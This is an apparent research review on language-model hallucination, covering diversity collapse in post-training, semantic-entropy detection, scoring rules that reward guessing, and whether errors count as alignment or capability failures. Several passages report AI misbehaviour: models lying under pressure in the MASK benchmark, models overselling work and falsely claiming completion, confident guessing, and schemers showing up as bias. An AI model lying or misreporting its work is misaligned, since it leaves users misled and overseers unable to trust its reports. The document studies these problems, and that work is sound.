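| Model | Training so far | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Pretraining | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | All post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All post-training | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B | All post-training | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Zephyr 7B | Pretraining | 0.0% | 9.28 |
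| Zephyr 7B | Fine-tuning on examples | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Pretraining | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Fine-tuning on examples | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and fine-tuning on examples does not, but the table supports this only weakly. In Zephyr, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight, and fine-tuning removed as many groups as DPO did. In Tulu 3, the 0.5% is a single question, and the number of groups went up in the last stages. Qwen3 shows by far the largest effect, but its developers haven't published a version from between the stages, so outsiders can't tell which stage was responsible.

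The grouping method matters even more than the model. For the same 200 questions and the same Qwen3 answers, grouping by overlapping text gave 28.5%, and grouping by two-way entailment gave 6% to 9%, depending on the entailment model. Grouping by distance between numerical representations gave 18% to 95.5%, depending on the threshold. Semantic entropy normally relies on entailment, so the 6% to 9% figure is the most relevant to it. But the entailment version scored only 0.50 to 0.51 on these questions, so unanimous answers can't be the only reason it fails on TruthfulQA.

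### Which stage of training removes the variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. Its developer, Ai2, released the model at every stage and in several lineages. The Think and Instruct lineages both go through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but Think is trained on reasoning written by only two other models, while Instruct is trained on data from a broader mix of sources.

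Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. The table shows how much each training stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Stage | Think, average of 15 tasks | Think, TruthfulQA | Instruct, average of 15 tasks | Instruct, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
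| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −66 | −38 | −7 |
| DPO | −4 | −13 | −23 | −48 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | 0 | −5 | −12 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 21 | 34 | 33 |

On TruthfulQA, the Instruct lineage fits Liu's account, since most of its loss of diversity occurs during DPO. The Think lineage contradicts that account, because two thirds of its diversity disappears during fine-tuning, before DPO begins. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, and not just the training method, affect the stage at which the loss occurs.

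The comparison isn't clean, because Instruct's fine-tuning starts from the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned. But it does show that a later round of training can restore diversity that an earlier round removed. On TruthfulQA, the extra fine-tuning on broader data raised diversity from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the pretrained model's 0.353.

Reinforcement learning restored a little diversity in the Think lineage on average, but none on TruthfulQA. In the Instruct lineage it removed more diversity, especially on GSM8K math problems, where the loss equaled 37% of the pretrained model's diversity. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the answers.

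Distance between representations is also an imperfect guide to whether answers agree. Karouzos and colleagues used a second measure, based on entailment, which is 0 when all the answers entail one another and 1 when they are logically unrelated. On TruthfulQA it changed little, from 0.97 after pretraining to 0.99 for the final Think model and 0.90 for Instruct. The measure is crude because it matches sentences by their position in each answer, but the result suggests that many of the post-trained answers became more alike without making the same claim.

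Some of the lost variety was in mistakes. On GSM8K, the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 56% to 93% in the Think lineage, and fewer errors mean fewer different answers. On TruthfulQA, however, accuracy at the first attempt fell from 10.0% to 8.6% for Think and 8.1% for Instruct. The share of questions with at least one right answer among 16 answers fell from 28.5% to about 19% in both. On roughly one question in eleven, resampling no longer produced a right answer that the pretrained model had sometimes given.

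Taking the most common answer also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to models converging on the misconception. But it lowered the pretrained model's accuracy too, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so a wrong answer was already the most common one on some questions before post-training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Grading separately affects whether a model answers at all. As the SimpleQA results showed, a test rewards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because a search sometimes finds nothing and the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining.

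"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which another model scores each answer from 1 to 10. Even under its guidelines, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The same rule can also reward giving one guess every time. Suppose the pretrained model's probabilities for the bridge match the real odds, so that on questions like this its top answer is right 40% of the time. If the model samples its answer, its average score is

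$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30.$$

If a model always answers 1912, its average score is 0.40. Training that maximises this score would therefore favour the fixed guess, which produces a consistent error on 60% of such questions. But a post-trained model can fail to abstain and still vary its guesses, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average score is

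$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Guessing 1912 would then score $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$ on average, so the model should abstain.

Some national exams have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the target should appear in the question and that existing benchmarks should adopt it, since developers may ignore a separate test for hallucinations. A single model could then do well at every target by abstaining more often as the target rises.

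The rule works only if the model's confidence is realistic. If preference training has raised its confidence in 1912 to 0.97, that confidence would give answering an expected score of 0.88, but the model would still average −1.4. The case for changing the grading is also mostly theoretical. Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but don't compare the same model trained under both rules.

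### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from an older model, GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published in 2023, based on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability that the model gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was clearly worse afterwards.

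Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same pattern in their much broader 2025 tests. Simhi and colleagues saw high certainty in some of Mistral's errors, and this too was more marked after post-training.

Liu (2026) tested only the post-trained Qwen3, so the results can't show whether post-training changed its confidence, but the model was highly overconfident. On TruthfulQA, it judged about 90% of its answers to be true when only about 42% were correct. Liu also estimated the chance of error from token entropy, and the estimates differed from the actual error rates by an average of 0.18. Fitting a simple curve to questions with known answers cut this gap to 0.02.

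A correction of this kind makes the probabilities better calibrated, but it doesn't help to find the errors. The curve changes the scores but keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. A right answer and a repeated wrong answer that had the same score before the correction still have the same score after it.

### Training a model to vary its answers

If training can make answers too uniform, more training might make them vary again. Li, Dai and Li tried this in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (July 2026). In their earlier pilot test on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

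Li and colleagues tried two kinds of training. In varied fine-tuning, the model learns from several differently worded versions of the right answer to each question. In varied DPO, the preferred response is a list of differently worded answers and the rejected response is a list of near copies. All the versions mean the same thing, so neither method trains the model to change its meaning or to recognise when it is unsure. They hoped that changing the wording would change the meaning of a guess but not of an answer the model knows well.

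The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The table averages the results over the nine pairings of model and dataset.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 40% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.74 | 35% |
| Varied fine-tuning | 0.75 | 39% |
| Varied DPO | 0.75 | 41% |
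| Varied fine-tuning, then varied DPO | 0.76 | 39% |

Detection improved, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the largest gain. In some pairings of model and dataset, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the varied methods. For Mistral on SQuAD, for example, it scored 0.749, compared with 0.710 for varied fine-tuning and 0.698 for varied DPO.

Fine-tuning also changed which questions the models got wrong, so the AUROCs are harder to compare. If a model starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly, and its new errors vary, the detector's AUROC can rise even if the detector catches none of the old errors. Varied DPO gives the cleanest evidence, since its AUROC rose by about 0.03 with no loss of accuracy on average. Combining it with varied fine-tuning gave a larger gain, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 5 to 8 percentage points.

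Li and colleagues also measured the share of hallucinations that a detector would miss if it let through 80% of the right answers. On NQ-Open, varied fine-tuning cut this share from 33.7% to 19.0%. The drop on SQuAD was smaller, from 30.3% to 22.4%.

One of their example questions is what colour uniform the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and the correct answer is white. Before the training, the model said "Orange" nine times out of nine. Afterwards its answers included deep blue, silver-and-gold, black-and-gold and crimson-and-gold. The training had turned a consistent error into an arbitrary confabulation, which semantic entropy can flag, but the model was no closer to the right answer. The training can also make right answers worse. When asked what substance yields oxygen and hydrogen through electrolysis, the model said "Water" before the training, but its main answer afterwards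 was "Water electrolyte pair".

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get more variety. Li and colleagues tested temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, and their best fine-tuned model beat the original in every comparison, by 0.002 to 0.164. But they chose the best of their training methods separately for each comparison, which inflates the result.

They also tested whether a fine-tuned model's semantic entropy could be used to judge the original model's answers. Using the fine-tuned model only as a detector would avoid any loss of accuracy. The AUROC averaged 0.69 over the nine pairings, slightly below the 0.71 from resampling the original model directly.

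## What the distinction implies for calling an error an alignment or a capability failure

Whether to call an error a capability failure or an alignment failure depends on what else the model could have answered. The pattern of its wrong answers doesn't show this, because post-training can make a model repeat a guess. Researchers therefore need another way to check what the model could have done.

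### Two definitions of misalignment

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed such a check for Codex, an OpenAI model that completes computer programs. Suppose a model outputs B although the user would have preferred A. Chen and colleagues call the model misaligned if two conditions hold:

- the model is capable of outputting A;
- the model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

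A model counts as "capable" of a task it doesn't normally do if someone can get it to do the task by improving the prompt, fine-tuning the model on far less data than it saw in pretraining, or altering its internals. The technique must draw on something the model already has. This requirement matters for facts, because fine-tuning a model on one sentence about a stranger's birthday would make it answer correctly by teaching it the fact.

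To test Codex, Chen and colleagues put three solved programming problems before each new one. In some prompts the three solutions were correct, and in others they contained subtle bugs, such as a single wrong character. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. An instruction to write correct code despite the bugs helped only a little. Codex was capable of writing better code, since it did so after correct examples. Chen and colleagues also assumed that it could easily learn to recognise the instruction, so they concluded that it was misaligned.

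They also considered whether the problem was instead a lack of robustness, since the model might be unable to write good code after seeing very unfamiliar buggy examples. They thought this unlikely because the training data contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

Chen and colleagues offer these two conditions as sufficient for misalignment. A model that doesn't meet both may still be misaligned, since perhaps nobody has found the prompt that brings out A. Likewise, an error that persists through every rewording tried is only provisionally a capability failure.

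*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition, on which an aligned system behaves as a human wants. It traces misaligned behaviour to mistakes that designers make when they specify a system, whether in the training data, in the training process, or in what they planned for unfamiliar situations. The paper counts factual inaccuracies in scraped web text as a mistake in the data. A model that repeats a myth from the web is therefore misaligned on this definition, even if it cannot produce the truth.

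It is hard to say which hallucinations this definition would exclude. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text were free of errors. Anyone who regards those objectives as a design mistake could call an invented birthday an alignment failure too.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a narrower idea, intent alignment, which requires only that a system tries to do what a human wants. An ignorant system could then make mistakes without being misaligned. But they point out that nobody knows how to define "trying" mathematically for an AI, and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. Chen and colleagues' conditions are easier to use because they concern only what a model can do.

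### Varying answers and the option of saying "I don't know"

The simplest argument for calling an error a capability failure is that a model lacks the fact if it gives a different answer each time it is asked. The model can't state a fact it lacks.

Varying answers don't always mean that a model lacks the fact, but suppose it does, as DeepSeek-V3 probably did when it gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The user had asked for the date only if the model knew it, and so would have preferred either the true date or an admission of ignorance to a false date. Chen and colleagues' conditions can give a different result for each of these two outputs.

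If the model has no information about the true date, it fails the first condition for giving that date. Almost any chatbot meets the first condition for writing "I don't know", but the second is harder to meet. A user wants that reply only when the model would otherwise be wrong, so the model has to be able to distinguish the birthdays it can give correctly from those it can't.

Brief fine-tuning could test whether a model's wrong guesses are alignment or capability failures. Researchers could train the model on a few examples of abstaining, then ask it about 50 birthdays it used to get right and 50 it used to get wrong. If it abstains on 5 of the first group and 45 of the second, it could tell the two groups apart, and its earlier wrong guesses were alignment failures. If it abstains on 45 of each, it has only learned to say it doesn't know, whether or not it does.

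Hallucination detectors provide indirect evidence on the second condition. Tan and colleagues' probes could usually distinguish inconsistent errors from right answers, so the models' activations contained information about these errors.

A good probe doesn't prove that the model itself can use the information it detects. Kim and colleagues' test provides more direct evidence, because the models sometimes answered "I don't know" when that option was allowed.

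A reader argues the opposite in a comment on Redwood Research's blog. Ideally a model would tell people when it lacks a capability, but doing so is itself a capability that current models largely lack. If that is right, not knowing the date and guessing it are both capability failures.

The comment responds to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which argues that current models are misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and say they have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, where judging its own work may be much harder for a model than recognising that it doesn't know someone's birthday. The reader's objection is therefore stronger for a long programming project than for trivia.

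Kalai and colleagues blame confident guessing on how models are graded, which is a plausible cause of the guess. A model that could abstain but guesses because of this grading closely fits the definition of an alignment failure. The argument from varying answers therefore applies to the model's lack of the fact but not to its confident guess.

### Repeated errors as bias

A second argument treats repeated errors as signs of misalignment. It draws on the statistical distinction between bias, the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, the scatter of the attempts around their average. A rifle has bias if every shot lands to the left of the target, and variance if the shots land all around the centre. A model that always gives the same false answer resembles the rifle with bias, and so does a model that steadily pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

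In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in a large study of whether advanced AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by acting inconsistently, with no stable goal. They used several versions of the calculation, the simplest based on the Brier score, a standard measure of prediction error.

For a multiple-choice question, write each sampled answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If $f$ is the list for one sample, $\hat f$ is the average over all samples and $y$ is the list for the right answer, then

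$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\hat f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model's output never changes and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included the science questions in GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems and automatic tests check the fixes. Another set of questions covered safety topics, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

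Hägele and colleagues generally drew at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each. The variance in these tests therefore includes the effects of both changing the prompt and resampling.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer. This held across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. On SWE-bench, the share rose with the number of actions a model took.

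Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, which could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the half with longer reasoning, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

Model size had less consistent effects. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on the easiest MMLU questions, but a similar or larger share on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Majority voting doesn't remove bias either.

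In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues take the results as evidence that future failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like an AI pursuing goals that nobody trained it to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If they are right, studying goals that developers specify badly becomes relatively more important.

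### Why bias isn't the same as misalignment

Bias measures only how far a model's average output is from the right one. If a model answers "1 January" to every question about a birthday, nearly all its error is bias, but the repeated date doesn't serve any goal. The trigram model that writes "out of his mind" about a woman also makes a consistent error that serves no goal.

A model's error can be pure bias even when the model reports that it is uncertain. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for the probability that each option was right. A model with no information about a question could accurately report its uncertainty by giving each of the four options 25% every time. Because its output never varies, its variance is zero and all of its error counts as bias. This measure doesn't distinguish it from a model that always pursues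 the wrong goal.

The measure also fails to match the division between varying and repeated errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sampled answer is right, and let $C$ be the chance that two wrong answers coincide, as in Althoubi's measure. For a single question, the Brier version of variance's share works out as

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} = \frac{1 + p - (1-p)\,C}{2}.$$

If a model is never right and spreads its answers evenly over $n$ wrong options, then $p = 0$ and $C = 1/n$, so the share is $(1 - 1/n)/2$. It approaches one half as $n$ grows but never reaches it, so more than half of the error counts as bias however widely the answers scatter. The table compares this with other cases.

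| How the model answers | $p$ | $C$ | Variance's share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three wrong options, equally often | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All 365 dates, equally often | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |

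The share of a model's error that is variance depends heavily on how often the model is right, and sorting errors into varying and repeated ones does not account for this. The model in the last row always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, yet its error is 90% variance, compared with only half for the model that invents birthdays and almost never repeats an answer.

These figures apply to the Brier version. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. With that version, variance's share in the second row of the table is about 0.63 for a question with four options. The exact figure depends on a tiny constant that Hägele and colleagues add to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In the last row the share is close to 1, so an error that repeats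 whenever the model is wrong still counts almost entirely as variance. Hägele and colleagues report the same general pattern whichever version they use.

The formula also helps to reconcile Hägele and colleagues' main finding with Althoubi's, which seems to contradict it. Althoubi found that turning reasoning on made Qwen3's wrong answers more alike, raising $C$ from 0.379 to 0.509 in one comparison. If reasoning also raised the probability of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, variance's share of the error would rise from 0.45 to 0.70, even though the remaining wrong answers agreed more often. The studies also differ in what they compared. Althoubi turned reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter.

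### Published criticism and the replies

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to inferring misalignment from bias. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpreted this as models learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably. The post argues that the smaller models missed the target because they couldn't reach it, which differs from being disposed to aim elsewhere.

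The post also objects to measuring the share of error that comes from variance instead of the amount. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, nearly all of its error is variance, but the post argues that this is no reason to believe the model won't pursue harmful goals. At the other extreme, a broken model that always gives the same output gets a perfect score for consistency.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, accepts the point about the broken model but defends the measure. He thinks a model with high variance and low bias would be in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next. He also questions the contrast between ability and propensity, arguing that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way and that a lack of ability could cause one.

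His reply works if "propensity" means any stable tendency. But that definition weakens the case for treating bias as a sign of misalignment, because most people would call a tendency that comes from a lack of ability a capability failure. Deciding between the labels would still require finding out whether the model could have done otherwise, which the bias-variance calculation doesn't show.

Other commenters on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disagree about what variance shows. One points out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a very capable player can look inconsistent. Another defends the study, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually have no reason to act at random. Scattered failures would then be some evidence against such a goal, though this commenter calls the study's evidence extremely weak.

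One of the paper's researchers conceded in the same discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence", while the later text uses "error-incoherence". The researchers also revised their blog post to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. The new name makes the measure sound much less like a test for misalignment.

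Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the distance between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the developers intended. If graders reward confident guesses, a model that always guesses is following its training objective, and the fault lies in the objective. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so their results provide little evidence about how often badly chosen objectives cause repeated errors.

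### Honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

Sohl-Dickstein also argues that a model scheming against its developers would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome they didn't want. But a model that repeats a myth it learned would show up as bias too, so repetition alone can't separate an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate them by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing encourages it to lie. They ask three times in neutral wording, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts that belief is a lie. If the answers disagree, the model has no belief to contradict, so it can't lie. By this test, a myth that a model repeats in both settings is an honest mistake,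 while an invented birthday that changes between neutral answers is neither an honest mistake nor a lie. Among ten models tested in early 2025, the share of scenarios in which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The comparison would miss a model that gave the same deliberate falsehood in the neutral setting. It also relies on scenarios with a clear reason to mislead, because Ren and colleagues don't check for intent separately.

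Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception classifies some errors differently, because it requires neither belief nor intention. On their account, a false statement is deceptive if a person responds as though it were true and the response benefits the system, for example through a higher reward. In the earlier example, reviewers rewarded a model for saying that a bridge opened in 1912 when it really opened in 1908. If they rewarded the answer because they believed the date, it was deceptive in this sense, even though the model had no information that the date was wrong. If the model also gave 1912 whenever someone asked neutrally, Ren and colleagues would count the same answer as an honest mistake.

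### The tests applied to five errors

The table applies Chen and colleagues' conditions to five kinds of error. The labels are provisional, since nobody has run the full test on any of these examples.

| Error | Provisional label | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented birthday (three different dates in three attempts) | Capability failure for the missing date, alignment failure for guessing | Rewordings bring out the right date far more often than chance, so the model had it. Or neither a probe nor brief fine-tuning separates known birthdays from unknown ones, so the model couldn't have abstained selectively. |
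| Absorbed misconception (the Great Wall myth in every sample) | Alignment failure | No prompt, brief fine-tuning or probe on the model's activations brings out the truth. |
| Error despite knowledge (wrong in the school-project conversation, right elsewhere) | Alignment failure | The model stays wrong in that conversation even with a clear instruction and brief fine-tuning. |
| Letter-counting slip (2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK") | Capability failure | The same model counts correctly when a prompt tells it to spell the word out first. |
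| Guess fixed by post-training (1912 in nearly every sample) | Capability failure for the missing date, alignment failure for guessing | The right date wins when a probe chooses among candidate dates. Or no probe can tell fixed guesses from facts, so the model couldn't have known when to abstain. |

Whether an error varies or repeats across samples doesn't determine its labels. The birthday answer varies and the fixed guess repeats, yet they get the same labels. The absorbed misconception also repeats, but its labels differ from those of the fixed guess. The pattern across samples is useful mainly for deciding which further test to run.

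When a model repeats a misconception absorbed from its training data, whether the error is an alignment or a capability failure depends on whether the model has also learned the truth. It probably has if the misconception is a popular myth, because the web contains corrections as well as the myth. GPT-3 did best on TruthfulQA with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, so it could have avoided at least some of its falsehoods.

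A rare falsehood such as "vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to classify. A model trained before anyone had exposed the phrase might have seen no correction and might be unable to work out that the technique doesn't exist. Its error would then be a capability failure by Chen and colleagues' test. Kenton and colleagues would call it an alignment failure whether or not the model could work this out, because the false phrase was in the training data.

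Errors despite knowledge meet the first condition most clearly, because Simhi and colleagues used only questions that the model had already answered correctly. However, the model's recall may not be robust, because the childlike conversation might be unusual enough to disrupt it. Chen and colleagues' reply about buggy code would apply here if the training data contained many similar messages, which seems likely for messages from a child asking about homework.

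The second condition is less clearly met in the conversation about Bob's test, where the model may be portraying a believable student. To check, researchers could add a sentence asking for the correct answer. If the model then answers correctly, the error came from misunderstanding the request. Brief fine-tuning could show whether the model can learn to tell the two requests apart without that sentence.

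Letter counting shows a problem with the test. DeepSeek-R1's correct count doesn't show what DeepSeek-V3 could do, because they are different models. If V3 also counted correctly when told to spell the word, a better prompt would have brought out the right answer. V3 can presumably infer that a user who asks for a count wants the correct one. Its original miscount would then be misalignment under Chen and colleagues' conditions.

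Many people would resist calling this an alignment failure, because nothing suggests that the model was aiming at a wrong count. Whether the error counts as an alignment or a capability failure depends on how the tester describes the preferred output. If the preferred output is the right number given immediately, with no working, V3 may be incapable of it. If it is a reply that spells the word and then gives the number, V3 may be able to produce it but not usually do so. Both descriptions fit what the user wanted, so a report on such an error should state which one it uses.

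The fixed guess is the hardest of the five to identify from outside. Resampling the post-trained model gives the same answer almost every time, as it would for a learned falsehood. If the developer has released the pretrained version, researchers can resample that too. Scattered dates before post-training would suggest a guess that post-training then made consistent, while a steady 1912 would suggest that the model had learned the wrong date from its training text. For most leading models, only the developer can make this comparison.

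The comparison shows where the error came from, but not whether the post-trained model could have abstained. Training may leave a trace of the original uncertainty in the activations, where a probe could find it, or it may erase that trace. If the trace is gone, the model can no longer identify the date as a guess, and Chen and colleagues' second condition fails. Kenton and colleagues' definition would still make the error an alignment failure, because the developer caused it by rewarding the guess.

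### Whether one error can have both labels

Some of these disagreements disappear if the labels can overlap. Kenton and colleagues' broad definition allows this, because a system behaves as people want only if it both tries to help and is competent enough to succeed. An ignorant system can therefore fail the broad test but pass the narrower test of intent. Sohl-Dickstein's view that a lack of ability can cause a propensity also allows both labels. On that view, a model that always answers "1 January" because it has no better information would have both a stable tendency and a gap in its knowledge.

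*Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?*, a post on a personal blog, goes further and argues that people should stop sorting such problems into safety and capability. It calls the division counterproductive because it suggests that more advanced systems must be less safe, or that safer ones must be less capable. The post uses hallucination as its example because reducing it seems to improve both. But the argument is about how to describe progress in AI, and a change that improves both safety and capability can still correct errors with very different causes.

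The causes of an error matter when developers choose a remedy. OATML argues that the kinds of error that semantic entropy misses have different mechanisms and need different solutions. A single wrong answer can also combine problems that need different solutions. Looking up the date of the bridge would supply the missing fact, but the model would still guess about the next bridge that isn't in the database. Rewarding abstention could stop the guessing, but the model still wouldn't know the date. A developer who records the whole answer only as a "capability failure" or an "alignment failure" is likely to fix one problem and miss the other.
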